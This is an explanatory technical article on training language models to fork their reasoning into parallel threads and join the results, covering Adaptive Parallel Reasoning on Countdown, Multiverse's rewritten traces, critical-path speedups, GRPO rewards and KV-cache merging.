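# Training language models by reinforcement learning to fork and join their own reasoning

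## How a language model can split its reasoning and bring it back together

Large language models write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Models for hard problems write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning is often far longer than the answer. Since 2025, researchers have trained some of these models to divide their reasoning into threads, continuous runs of tokens that several instances of the model write at the same time, and then to merge the results and carry on. The model writes both the command that starts the threads (the fork) and the command that ends them (the join). It learns how to use these commands through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced the approach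 on a small arithmetic puzzle, and later versions run inside commercial products.

### Why long reasoning is slow

A language model runs in two phases. In prefill, the hardware processes the whole prompt at once. In decoding, it produces the output one token at a time, because each new token depends on all the tokens before it. Longer outputs therefore take longer to produce, as Ma and Patterson (2026) note in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. Adding chips does little to speed up a single chain of tokens. Most of the delay comes from fetching the model's weights, its billions of learned numbers, from memory for each token. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), the chip uses each fetched weight matrix only once before the next step, and its arithmetic units meanwhile stand idle.

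Parallel threads are attractive because they can use that spare capacity. If four threads run together, the chip can read the weights once to generate a token in each of them. It still has to read each thread's key-value cache (stored intermediate results for the tokens that thread has already processed) separately, so the saving is incomplete.

*Parason* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that reasoning on difficult problems can run to hundreds of thousands or even millions of tokens. If a model generates 100 tokens a second, a million tokens would take nearly three hours.

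Long reasoning also fills the context window, the amount of text a model can draw on when it produces the next token. Documentation from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives Claude Fable 5.2 a window of one million tokens and counts the model's own output and thinking toward it. Quality may decline well before the window is full. In Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), 18 models became less reliable as their input grew, even on simple tasks. The effect seems to depend on the task, though. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) padded programming questions with up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code, and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 63.2% of them, against 62.2% without padding. Waiting time is therefore the better supported of the two complaints about long reasoning.

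### Schemes in which people fix the structure

In the parallel reasoning methods that came before trained forking, a person decides in advance what will run in parallel. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the simplest of these, self-consistency, which samples many complete solutions to the same question and returns the most common final answer. Sampling 40 solutions raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Voting needs answers that can match exactly, such as numbers, so it does not work directly for essays or proofs.

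Best-of-N selects an answer by score instead of by vote. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) trained a second model, a verifier, to estimate the probability that a solution is correct, then sampled 100 solutions to each problem and returned the one the verifier scored highest.

Apart from speed, one reason to keep threads separate is that solutions written in isolation differ from one another. Gu and colleagues compared independent attempts with sequential ones, where the model sees one or more of its earlier solutions before trying again. The sequential attempts did worse on both competition mathematics and programming, even though they had more information and should in principle have done at least as well. Applying the same vote or selection to them narrowed the gap in some cases but never closed it. The padding test had already ruled out context length as the cause,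 which left a lack of exploration. A model that could see its previous answer thought for less time and often repeated itself, sometimes word for word. With up to eight earlier solutions in the context, average thinking fell below 2,000 tokens.

Generating samples in isolation leads to repeated work. Each sample starts from the beginning, so 40 samples may all open with the same thousand tokens, and none can use the results of another.

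*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which alternative lines of reasoning share their early steps. A program prompts the model for several possible next steps, has it rate the partial solution each step leads to, keeps the best few and repeats. One test was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach 24. GPT-4 solved 4% of the harder games when it wrote a single chain of reasoning, and 9% when the answer was chosen by a vote over 100 chains. The tree search, keeping five partial solutions at each step, solved 74%. Choosing the best of 100 separate chains, with perfect knowledge of which were correct, would have solved only 49%. About 60% of the chains had already failed at their first step, which explains much of the difference, because the search can drop a bad first step while a chain has to continue from it.

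But Yao and colleagues had to decide, for each task, what counted as a step, how to propose and rate steps, and which search algorithm to run. For the Game of 24, they fixed the number of steps at three, with one equation in each. Someone who does not know a good way to divide a problem cannot write such a program for it.

A fixed scheme also wastes effort on easy problems. Xie and Lian (2026), in *Adaptive parallel reasoning*, object that it would impose the same parallel structure on the sum 25 + 42 as on a hard geometry question. (Lian co-led ThreadWeaver, one of the alternative systems.) When the model writes the fork and join commands itself, as part of the text it generates, it can do the sum in a single thread. For the geometry question, it can give each thread a different job, read the results, and fork again. The commands are also ordinary tokens, so training can make them more or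 less likely, whereas training can't adjust a hand-written search program this way.

### One cycle of fork and join

Formats vary between systems, but the cycle of splitting and rejoining is much the same. *ThreadWeaver* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) runs it with ordinary text-generation software and a small control program around the model. A puzzle from Zhang and colleagues illustrates the cycle: make 24 from 6, 9, 9 and 10.

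1. The model begins in a single parent thread. It restates the puzzle and considers how to approach it. This text is the prefix.
2. It writes a marker that opens a parallel block, followed by a short list of subtasks: look for a 4 among 9, 9 and 10, to multiply by 6; try a division starting from 9 × 10; check for simpler routes. A second marker closes the list.
3. The control program detects the closing marker, pauses the parent and sends the same model one request for each subtask. These requests become the child threads, which run at the same time and cannot read one another.
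4. Each child stops at its own end marker. The first has found nothing, and the second has found that 9 × 10 ÷ 6 + 9 = 24. Once all the children have stopped, the control program places their output in the parent's text. This is the join.
5. The parent continues from the joined text, either to a final answer or to another fork.

The choices of what a child receives and what it returns matter later. In the system of Lian and colleagues, each child has the question, the prefix and the whole list of subtasks in its context, whereas Pan and colleagues give it only the text that the parent passes down. A child can return the thread's full text or a thread summary, which is a shorter message that it writes for the parent. On the arithmetic puzzle of Pan and colleagues, a successful child returns only its solution path and a failed one returns no solution.

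How much information a short return loses depends on how the threads are related. In the puzzle above, they are mostly alternative attempts, and the parent doesn't need the details of the failed ones. In other problems, the parent needs the result from every thread. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a geometry solution that computes two distances separately and then puts both into one formula.

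### The critical path and the limit on speed

Suppose that in the puzzle the prefix and list take 400 tokens, the three threads take 900, 600 and 300, and the ending takes 200. The model generates 400 + 900 + 600 + 300 + 200 = 2,400 tokens in total. Because the threads overlap, the join has to wait only for the longest one, so the user's wait corresponds to 400 + 900 + 200 = 1,500 tokens. This is the critical path, the longest chain of tokens that the model must produce one after another.

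Dividing 2,400 by 1,500 gives a speedup of 1.6. Other ways of arranging the same 2,400 tokens give different results:

| Arrangement of the 1,800 tokens between prefix and ending | Critical path | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| One thread | 2,400 | 1 |
| Threads of 900, 600 and 300 | 1,500 | 1.6 |
| Three threads of 600 | 1,200 | 2 |
| Ever more, ever shorter threads | approaches 600 | approaches 4 |

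The last row is a case of Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl formulated in 1967. If a fraction p of the work can run in parallel on n processors, the speedup is

S(n) = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Here p is 1,800 / 2,400, or 0.75. With n = 3, the formula gives a speedup of 2, which assumes three equal threads. Uneven threads give a smaller speedup. As n grows, the speedup approaches 1 / (1 − p), which is 4, because adding threads doesn't shorten the 600 tokens that come before the fork and after the join. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that a task that is 95% parallel can run up to 20 times as fast, and one that is half parallel at most twice as fast.

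They also tested the law on teams of one to five language-model agents, with twenty programming subtasks divided among the agents beforehand. Teams sped up most when 18 of the subtasks were independent, and hardly at all when 16 depended on one another. Even on the most parallel tasks, speedups overall were significantly below the theoretical bound, although the shortfall for Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone was not significant. Because the agents did not choose how to divide the work, the experiment is relevant to the bound but gives little indication of how close a model trained to fork its reasoning would come to it.

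The puzzle shows one reason for falling short. The second thread has the answer after 600 tokens, but the parent waits another 300 for the first thread to fail. *Second Thought* (2026) lists this wait for the slowest branch as a general drawback of parallel reasoning. The figure of 1.6 is also generous. A single-threaded model that tried the same routes in order would have stopped when the second one worked, after 400 + 900 + 600 + 200 = 2,100 tokens, without starting the third. Compared with that run, forking is 1.4 times as fast and uses 300 more tokens. A speedup computed from the parallel run's own total can therefore overstate what a user gains. Token counts also leave out the overhead of starting threads and processing the joined text, which is why Pan and colleagues measured clock time alongside sequential tokens.

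Amdahl's law usually treats p as a property of the task, but with a forking model it also depends on the plan the model writes. If 200 of the 400 opening tokens could move into the threads without duplication, the sequential part would shrink to 400 tokens and the ceiling on speedup would rise from 4 to 6. In some problems, sequential work can't be moved into threads. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) gives the example of cellular automata, which are grids of cells where each state follows from the one before. A thread assigned to step 50 therefore can't start until step 49 is done.

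Forking shortens the wait, but it saves space in the parent's context window only if the join leaves out some of the threads' text. If the threads return their full text, the parent's context holds all 2,400 tokens by the end, as if it had never forked. If the last 50 tokens of each thread are a summary, and only the summaries return, the parent ends with 400 + 150 + 200 = 750 tokens. The critical path is 1,500 tokens in both cases, so it doesn't measure how much of the context window is used.

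### Training a model to fork

Language models do not write these commands by default, and Xie and Lian report that instructions alone were not enough to make base models produce parallel threads. Most training therefore begins with a cold start, a round of supervised learning in which the model learns to reproduce example traces that already contain forks and joins. Pan and colleagues generated their examples with a conventional puzzle-solving program. Lian and colleagues had a stronger language model mark and lightly rewrite the separable parts of ordinary single-threaded solutions. The cold start matters because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior, such as forking, that the model sometimes produces. During the cold start, however, the model only learns to fork where the examples do and does not try alternatives.

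Reinforcement learning supplies the trials. The basic signal is an outcome reward, which in the usual form, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Many of the forking systems turn this reward into training updates with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. The method comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model writes a group of answers, a program gives answer i a reward rᵢ, and the algorithm compares that reward with the rest of the group:

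Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The result, Aᵢ, is the advantage. If one answer in a group of four is correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer has one of about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct answer and lowers the probability of those in the wrong answers. A clipping rule limits how much an update can gain from changing these probabilities, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. If all four answers are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update.

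Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, including the fork command, the list of subtasks and the text of each child thread. If the only correct answer in a group happened to fork and the others did not, forking becomes more likely, whether or not it contributed to the success. Over many questions, such coincidences should tend to cancel out, and forks that help should become more likely. Within a correct answer, careless work in one child thread is reinforced as much as the work in the sibling that solved the problem, while good work in a child thread is discouraged if the final answer is wrong. An outcome reward also doesn't measure whether a summary matches the work behind it.

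Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. In a group of 64 answers, the size *DeepSeekMath* used, a lone correct answer has an advantage of about 7.9, whereas each correct answer has an advantage of 1 if half the group is correct. The division causes another problem when designers add a parallelism reward, a bonus for forking or for shortening the critical path. If every answer in a group is correct, only the bonuses differ, and dividing by their small standard deviation makes them weigh as much as correctness does in other groups. Lian and colleagues found that this made training unstable, so they subtract the mean without dividing.

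Without a bonus for forking, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 whether the model used one thread or ten. Forking then raises the average reward only if it makes correct answers more frequent, for instance by fitting more search into the same context window. With a bonus, a model can also raise its reward through forks that add nothing to the answer. In either case, the designers choose the reward and the example traces, but it takes experiments to find out what the models learn about when to fork and what to keep when the threads rejoin.

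## Adaptive Parallel Reasoning: spawn and join learned on a number puzzle

Pan and colleagues at UC Berkeley and UC San Francisco released the first of these systems in April 2025. They called it Adaptive Parallel Reasoning (APR), a name that Xie and Lian now use for the whole family of methods. They tested it on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player must combine four numbers to reach a target by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, using each number exactly once. For example, if the numbers are 22, 26, 31 and 53 and the target is 27, one solution is (53 − 22) / 31 + 26.

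Countdown takes a lot of searching to solve, but checking an answer takes only a line of arithmetic. Each move replaces two numbers with one, so a four-number puzzle always takes three moves. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) calculated the size of the search. Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair allows four operations, which makes 24 possible first moves. The second move has 12 possibilities and the third has 4, so there are 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 paths. A fifth number raises the total to 46,080.

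Language models could already search such a tree in a single thread. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) trained a model from scratch on the written-out searches of conventional solvers, including their dead ends. Its search accuracy was 25% higher than that of models trained only on the best path to each solution. But a search written this way has to fit in one context window.

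### What spawn and join do

APR adds two commands to the text the model can write. The first, spawn(msgs), takes a list of messages and starts one child thread for each. Each child starts with only its own message and has no access to the parent's earlier text or to anything its siblings receive or write. A child writes the second command, join(msg), to stop and send a message back to the parent. The parent then resumes with its own earlier text and the returned messages, but without the children's working in its context.

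In the example, the parent might begin with 53 − 22 = 31, which leaves 26, 31 and 31. It could then spawn three children, each with the moves so far and a different next step:

- The first child gets 31 / 31 = 1, which leaves 26 and 1. It finds 26 + 1 = 27 and returns the whole path.
- The second gets 31 − 26 = 5, which leaves 31 and 5. No operation on these gives 27, so it returns no solution path.
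- The third gets 31 + 26 = 57, which leaves 31 and 57, and it fails too.

The parent reads the one path that came back and writes it as the answer. If all three had failed, it could have kept searching from a different first move.

Lian and colleagues later gave a general definition in which a "reducer" combines the children's outputs at the join. In APR, the reducer is effectively a filter that lets through only successful paths.

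Leaving out the failures does little harm here, since one solution is enough, and it saves a lot of space. Ten children that each write 1,500 tokens produce 15,000 in total, nearly four times the parent's 4,096-token window. The parent does lose some information, because an empty return looks the same whether the child searched carefully or made an arithmetic mistake. In Countdown, such a mistake can make the child miss a solution, but a false solution is easy to catch.

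### From solver traces to reinforcement learning

Pan and colleagues trained their model from scratch, without pretraining on ordinary text. It follows the design of Meta's Llama 2 and has 228 million parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. Each thread, parent or child, has a context window of 4,096 tokens.

The cold start used search traces that a conventional solver wrote for 500,000 puzzles. The solver keeps a queue of positions, takes the first one, and lists the most promising moves from it, ranked by how near they come to a factor of the target. It usually puts the resulting positions at the back of the queue, but at some positions it starts a separate search for each of the next moves. These searches become the child threads in the trace. Child searches in the traces never start children of their own.

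The solver forks at a random 10% of positions because a reliable test for promising positions proved hard to write. The model therefore learns from the traces how to write a fork and what to do after one, but almost nothing about when forking is worthwhile. Pan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach it that.

The comparison model, SoS+, is an improved version of the serial model by Gandhi and colleagues. It has the same architecture as the forking model and was trained on the same number of puzzles, but its traces contain no forks. After supervised training, SoS+ solved 57.3% of test puzzles, compared with 49.5% for a model trained on the original kind of trace.

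The reinforcement learning stage ran for only 150 steps of GRPO, with groups of five answers to each puzzle. The reward depended only on the outcome, with no bonus for forking and no penalty for extra tokens. Each answer consisted of the parent thread and all its children, and training adjusted both, so in principle the model could learn when to fork, what to put in the messages, and how to search as a child thread.

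### Results against serial search

Pan and colleagues compared the two models in three ways, each time holding a different resource equal.

| Resource held equal | Forking model | Serial model |
|---|---|---|
| Context window of 4,096 tokens per thread | 83.4% | 60.0% |
| About 20,000 tokens in total | 80.1% | 66.6% |
| About 5 seconds of waiting time | 75.2% | 57.3% |

The first comparison has the largest gap and is the least even. Both models were trained with reinforcement learning, and no thread exceeds 4,096 tokens. But the forking model runs many threads and, after this training, generates about 16,700 tokens per puzzle, while the serial model must stop within a single window. The result supports the claim that forking gets around the window limit, but it does not show that forking makes better use of each token.

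The time comparison depends on hardware. It ran on a server with eight GPUs, one for the parent and seven for the children. A serial search has no children, so it uses only one GPU. For a user who has idle GPUs and wants an answer soon, 18 extra percentage points in the same five seconds is a real gain. An operator who could have used those GPUs to serve other customters might not think the gain justifies the extra hardware.

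The fairest of the three tests compared the models at equal total tokens, before any reinforcement learning. To spend 20,000 tokens, the serial model attempted each puzzle seven times and took a majority vote. Voting suits Countdown poorly because puzzles often have several correct solutions, which split the vote. Qin and colleagues found that voting on their own Countdown model did little better than a single attempt. Since answers are easy to check, a better baseline is to sample several and keep any that is right. Pan and colleagues also report this baseline. With eight attempts and about 24,000 tokens, the serial model found a correct answer to 68.4% of puzzles, 11.7 points below the forking model. The forking model reached 68.4% with 57.4% fewer tokens.

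The likely reason is that independent attempts repeat work, while the parent can give each child a different part of the search. The result is the paper's clearest evidence that coordinated threads outperform independent ones.

Below about 4,000 total tokens, however, the forking model did worse than a single serial search. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the tokens the model uses to write messages and manage threads, which on a small budget would be more useful in the search itself.

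The serial model might also have been trained on worse examples. The solver that generated them kept at most 5 candidate moves at each step, while the forking model's solver kept up to 15. When Pan and colleagues raised the serial limit to 15, accuracy fell from 57.3% to 50.9% because the longer traces no longer fitted in the window. They then trained only on traces that were correct and short enough to fit, which gave 56.5%. Neither change closed the gap with the forking model, at least within a window of 4,096 tokens.

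### What reinforcement learning changed

Reinforcement learning raised the forking model's accuracy from 75.5% to 83.4%. The average number of child threads rose 34.4%, from 6.1 to 8.2, and the average thread length rose 22.1%, from 1,471 to 1,796 tokens. Together these changes increased total tokens per puzzle by 52.5%. Because the number of threads grew more than their length, Pan and colleagues concluded that a broader search works better than a deeper one for Countdown.

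The model may have become more accurate with more tokens because it learned to search better, for example by choosing more promising moves to hand to its child threads, or only because it learned to search more. The solver traces had been labeled with their number of child threads, so Pan and colleagues could ask the model for a particular number. When they asked for ten, the maximum, accuracy was 83.2% before reinforcement learning and 83.3% after.

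Reinforcement learning therefore added almost nothing when the amount of search was fixed. The supervised model could already search as well as the final one, and it scored lower, at 75.5%, only because it started too few threads when the number wasn't set for it. Changing the thread setting would have given the same improvement without reinforcement learning.

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and at 0 it always picks the most probable one. The reinforcement learning figures above are all for temperature 0, the tested temperature at which both models did best after training.

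| Accuracy at temperature | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial, supervised only | 57.3% | 57.1% | 52.0% | 48.1% |
| Serial, after reinforcement learning | 60.0% | 59.3% | 59.1% | 58.1% |
| Forking, supervised only | 75.5% | 75.9% | 74.9% | 67.8% |
| Forking, after reinforcement learning | 83.4% | 82.9% | 81.3% | 76.4% |
| Ten threads, supervised only | 83.2% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 80.1% |
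| Ten threads, after reinforcement learning | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 81.9% |

The ten-thread result holds at every temperature except 1.0, where reinforcement learning adds 1.8 points. The model also generated its training answers at temperature 1.0, so it may have become slightly more reliable under random sampling.

The table is weak evidence that the model learned when to fork. When the trained model chose its own number of threads, it scored 0.4, 2.5 and 3.7 points below the supervised model with ten threads at three of the four temperatures. It matched that model only at temperature 0, where it used about eight threads. Matching it at all four with fewer threads would have suggested that the model saves threads on puzzles that don't need them. The average of 8.2 threads also doesn't show whether hard puzzles got more threads than easy ones. The reward gave the model no reason to be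 selective, since it didn't penalize unnecessary threads and an extra one might find a solution.

Pan and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning helps a forking model more than a serial one. At temperature 0, the serial model gained 2.7 points and the forking model 7.9. The serial model increased its tokens by only 20.9%, which fits their explanation that it was running out of context window while the forking model could add threads. But the serial model gained more at temperature 0.5 (7.1 points to 6.4) and at 1.0 (10.0 to 8.6). For stability, its training also used a penalty for drifting from the supervised model that was ten times as strong as the forking model's, which may have held it back. The forking model is more accurate at all three temperatures, but it gained more from reinforcement learning only at temperature 0.

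### How far the puzzle carries

Countdown suits parallel search unusually well. In the same month, Qin and colleagues compared serial and parallel search without any forking. They trained one small model to write out a search, including its dead ends, and another to write only a solution. They sampled the second model many times and counted a puzzle as solved if any sample was correct. With equal computation, repeated sampling did better on Countdown, while serial search did better on hard Sudoku puzzles.

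They suspected that search depth explained the difference. Countdown takes three moves, while a hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 empty cells, and each guess affects what can go in the others. To test this, they made a deeper Countdown by stacking two puzzles, so that the player had to reach a partial goal with four numbers before using the other four to reach the final target. Parallel sampling's lead shrank, and the serial model overtook it at some budgets. They also made Sudoku shallower by filling in about ten more cells, which shifted the results toward parallel sampling for the larger of two models and gave no clear result for the smaller.

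The preference for breadth that Pan and colleagues observed may therefore come from a very shallow search tree. The parallel samples in the Sudoku experiment could not share anything, but a forking model can use the results of one fork in the next. On a stacked puzzle, it could fork to find the partial goal, join, and fork again for the rest. Qin and colleagues did not train a forking model, so their results show where independent attempts stop helping, and forking with joins might keep helping beyond that point.

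They also applied GRPO to their serial Countdown model, which had solved 102 of 200 test puzzles, or 51%, with 4,096 tokens. Afterward it solved nearly 70% within the same limit, compared with 57% for the solver it had learned from. It also made different mistakes from the solver, which suggests that it had found new ways to search. So reinforcement learning can improve the choices a model makes in this game. The forking model may have had less room to improve, since it already solved more than 83% of puzzles with ten threads, and it was trained for only 150 steps. The ten-thread result therefore does not show that training a model to fork can only make it use more computation, rather than make better choices.

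A better serial model than SoS+ also seems possible. Qin and colleagues reached nearly 70% with 17 million parameters, while the serial model of Pan and colleagues had 228 million and reached 60.0%. The two groups used different puzzle sets and tokenized text differently, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

In a longer version of the paper, Pan and colleagues partly address some of the doubts about scale. They reportedly repeated the supervised comparison with a 600-million-parameter model and with Qwen2.5-1.5B, an Alibaba model already trained on ordinary text. The forking version of Qwen solved 80.2% of puzzles and the serial version 57.5%, a gap close to that between the models trained from scratch. On five-number puzzles with a window of up to 8,000 tokens, forking reportedly did better than serial reasoning once the budget passed about 3,500 tokens. The advantage seems to hold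 with a different model and a larger search tree, but all of these tests used Countdown puzzles.

The join would be harder on problems where the parent needs every thread's result, because the answer would be incomplete if any child returned nothing. The parent would also have to send its children more information. A Countdown position can be described in a few numbers, but a child working on part of a proof may need definitions and earlier results, which the parent would have to include in its message.

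Countdown also has a solver that can generate half a million forked searches on demand, but competition mathematics has no equivalent. Pan and colleagues suggested starting from a strong pretrained model and perhaps skipping the supervised stage. Unless training works without that stage, even a strong pretrained model will still need examples of forked reasoning.

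## Multiverse: learning to fork from rewritten traces, without reinforcement learning

*Multiverse* (Yang, An and colleagues, June 2025) converted 1,000 existing single-threaded solutions written by language models into a format with forks and joins, then trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate them. The training used no reinforcement learning, so the model is a useful comparison for the systems that do use it. Several of those systems also adopted the Multiverse format.

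### Parallel steps in ordinary reasoning

Yang and colleagues began with s1K-1.1, a set of hard questions with reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Both models had reasoned in a single thread. The researchers looked for places where neighboring steps did not use each other's results and so could have run at the same time. They found at least one in 99% of the R1 traces and 97% of the Gemini traces, and about seven per trace on average.

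They called branches collective if the result needs all of them, as in a case analysis, and selective if only some contribute, as when a model tries several approaches. About 79% of the branches in the R1 traces were collective. Zhang and colleagues later reported almost the reverse for the same model. They classed 68.5% of its parallelizable steps on a set of mathematics problems as alternative attempts. The two groups used different questions and counted different units, so the share probably depends a good deal on the method.

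Models do not readily make this structure explicit. Yang and colleagues described the possible parallel structures to R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked for them directly, but the models marked about 90% fewer of these structures than their ordinary traces implicitly contained. They also trained a small classifier to predict, from a model's internal state, whether a parallelizable stretch was about to begin, and it did no better than guessing. They concluded that models produce such stretches without recognizing them, though a small classifier that reads only the final layer could miss information stored elsewhere.

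### Map, process and reduce

The format borrows its three stages from MapReduce, a method that Google engineers published in 2004 for spreading a computation over many machines.

- **Map:** The model writes a Parallel tag and then a Goal section, which contains a numbered Outline for each subtask. This is the fork.
- **Process:** The inference engine, the software that runs the model, starts one isolated thread for each outline. Multiverse calls these threads paths.
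- **Reduce:** Once every path has ended, the model writes a Conclusion that combines their results. It then closes the parallel block and continues in a single thread.

One training question is how many fractions between 0 and 1, in lowest terms, have a numerator and denominator whose product is 20!. The original trace works through the primes one at a time, counting how many times each divides 20!. In the rewritten trace, each prime has its own path. The path for 2 adds 10 + 5 + 2 + 1 to get 18, the path for 3 adds 6 + 2 to get 8, and the conclusion lists the results.

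The conclusion is a thread summary, but it does not replace the paths. Their full text remains in the parent's context, which is why Yang and colleagues call the join lossless. They criticize the system of Pan and colleagues for discarding intermediate reasoning in its short messages. A lossless join saves no context space, however, and the conclusion adds some tokens.

A path can also contain a parallel block, and in principle these nested forks can save a great deal of time. To test every setting of 20 yes-or-no variables, a single thread may have to go through more than a million combinations, while a model that forks on one variable at a time reaches them all after 20 levels. However, it would need a million threads, and the training examples go only two levels deep. Lian and colleagues later adopted the format but allowed only one level, which they found often gave a significant speedup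 with less engineering and fewer data problems.

### How the traces were rewritten

Gemini 2.5 Pro converted each trace in five steps:

1. It summarized the trace as an outline of steps, including failed attempts, and split complicated steps into substeps.
2. It looked for neighboring steps that could run in parallel. The prompt told it to draw a link from step A to step B whenever B used A's output, and to group only steps with no links between them.
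3. It marked these groups in the outline.
4. It copied the original text back into the outline.
5. It added the goals and conclusions, and rewrote each path to make sense alone. This meant removing references to other paths and words such as "similarly" that imply an order.

After the fourth step, a program compared the copied text with the original by edit distance, the number of small changes needed to turn one text into the other. If the distance exceeded 20% of the longer text's length, Gemini had to try again. Another program checked the tags after the fifth step, but no similar check limited how much that step could change the wording.

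Gemini had the whole solution as input when it wrote the outlines, whereas the trained model has to write them before it has worked through any of the paths. Lian and colleagues noticed the same problem in their own rewritten traces, where the stronger model sometimes skipped steps that the trained model would need, because it already had the full solution.

The pipeline also keeps unnecessary work. In the 20! problem, each prime's full power must go to either the numerator or the denominator. With eight primes there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to do this, and half of them give a fraction below 1, so the answer is 128. The exponents don't affect the answer, but a model trained on the rewritten trace learns to compute them in parallel instead of skipping them.

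### Accuracy and speed

Yang and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for three hours on eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. They moved gradually from the original traces to the rewritten ones over eight passes. Only the prompts for the rewritten traces included an instruction to think "in parallel". They also trained a control model on the same data without the tags, goals and conclusions.

The tests were AIME 2024 and 2025 (an American math competition with 30 problems a year), MATH500 (500 competition problems) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

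| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 15.8% | 10.4% | 80.4% | 47.0% |
| Single-threaded control | 54.6% | 45.0% | 92.8% | 61.6% |
| Multiverse-32B | 53.8% | 45.8% | 91.8% | 60.7% |
| Total tokens ÷ critical path, Multiverse-32B | 1.18 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.17 |

The large gain over the original Qwen model comes from the reasoning in the traces, because the control improved just as much without forking. On AIME, the two trained models differ by less than one problem. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn the forked format with little or no loss of accuracy, but not that forking makes it more accurate.

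The gain in speed was small. A ratio of 1.18 means that the critical path was about 15% shorter than the total output. Without the words "in parallel" in the prompt, the ratio on AIME 2024 fell to 1.04. Lian and colleagues list both values as Multiverse's self-parallelism speedup, which compares the model's critical path with its own total output, not with the control's waiting time.

Yang and colleagues also report speedups of up to about two times per generated token, but only for unusually parallel answers. Most answers had parallelism ratios between 1.0 and 1.3, with an average speedup of 18.5%. A more direct test gave both models the same limit on sequential tokens, between 1,000 and 4,000. Multiverse-32B scored 2.23 percentage points higher than the control on GPQA-Diamond and 1.51 higher on MATH500. It can therefore score slightly higher in the same waiting time, at least with limits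 far below the 32,000 tokens of the main tests.

Multiverse-32B's speedup was limited because the model rarely wrote forks that shortened the critical path by much. The hardware could have run more threads with little slowdown, since the speedup grew in proportion to the parallelism even when the engine handled 128 requests at once. *ParaThinker* (Wen, Su and colleagues, 2025) found similar spare capacity with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one GPU, where 16 threads took less than twice as long as a single thread of the same length.

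### Why the caches do not fit together

At a join, the parent has to read the threads' output. The engine's key-value (KV) cache stores a key and a value for every processed token in each layer of the model. Attention compares a later token's query with the stored keys to determine how much of each value to use. The result also depends on the tokens' position numbers.

Take the earlier puzzle, with a 400-token opening and threads of 900, 600 and 300 tokens. Xie and Lian describe two problems with joining their caches:

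- **Positions overlap.** Every thread starts at position 401. The first runs to 1,300, the second to 1,000 and the third to 700, so three different tokens share position 500. In ordinary text, the second thread would start at 1,301.
- **Attention is missing.** The engine computed the second thread's keys and values without reference to the first thread. In ordinary text, they would reflect everything that came before.

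A model trained only on ordinary text has never encountered either pattern.

### Stitching the caches

Multiverse keeps the caches as they are and trains the model to work with them. Its engine is a modified version of SGLang, a widely used open-source engine, and it handles the puzzle as follows:

1. The three threads share one stored copy of the opening.
2. Each finished thread waits for the others.
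3. The engine lists the memory locations of the opening and the three threads as one sequence. It does not copy or recompute any of the threads' tokens.
4. The parent resumes from the position that the longest thread reached, about 1,300, and can attend to all three threads.

To prepare the model for this, Yang and colleagues changed the attention mask used in training. In simplified form, the attention that token i pays to token j is

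aᵢⱼ = softmax(qᵢ · kⱼ + Mᵢⱼ)

where q is the query, k is the key (both adjusted for position) and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The mask M is 0 where token i may read token j and −∞ where it may not, which makes the weight zero. An ordinary mask blocks only later tokens. Multiverse's mask also blocks tokens in sibling threads, and lifts that block for the conclusion and everything after it.

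Giving each thread its own range of positions would prevent overlap, but Wen and colleagues point out that the earlier threads would then be far from the parent's next token, and attention tends to weaken with distance. They let the positions overlap and add a learned marker to each thread's keys and values so that the model can tell the threads apart.

### Processing the text again

Lian and colleagues leave the engine unchanged. Their control program appends the text of each thread, one after another, to the opening. The engine then processes the result as a new prompt, so positions run in order and the second thread's keys and values depend on the first thread. The parent continues from the end of this text.

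Standard engines can reuse the cache for any opening stretch they have already processed. In the puzzle, that covers the 400-token opening and the first thread, which leaves 900 tokens to process again. Prefilling those tokens takes far less time than generating them did.

### What each method costs

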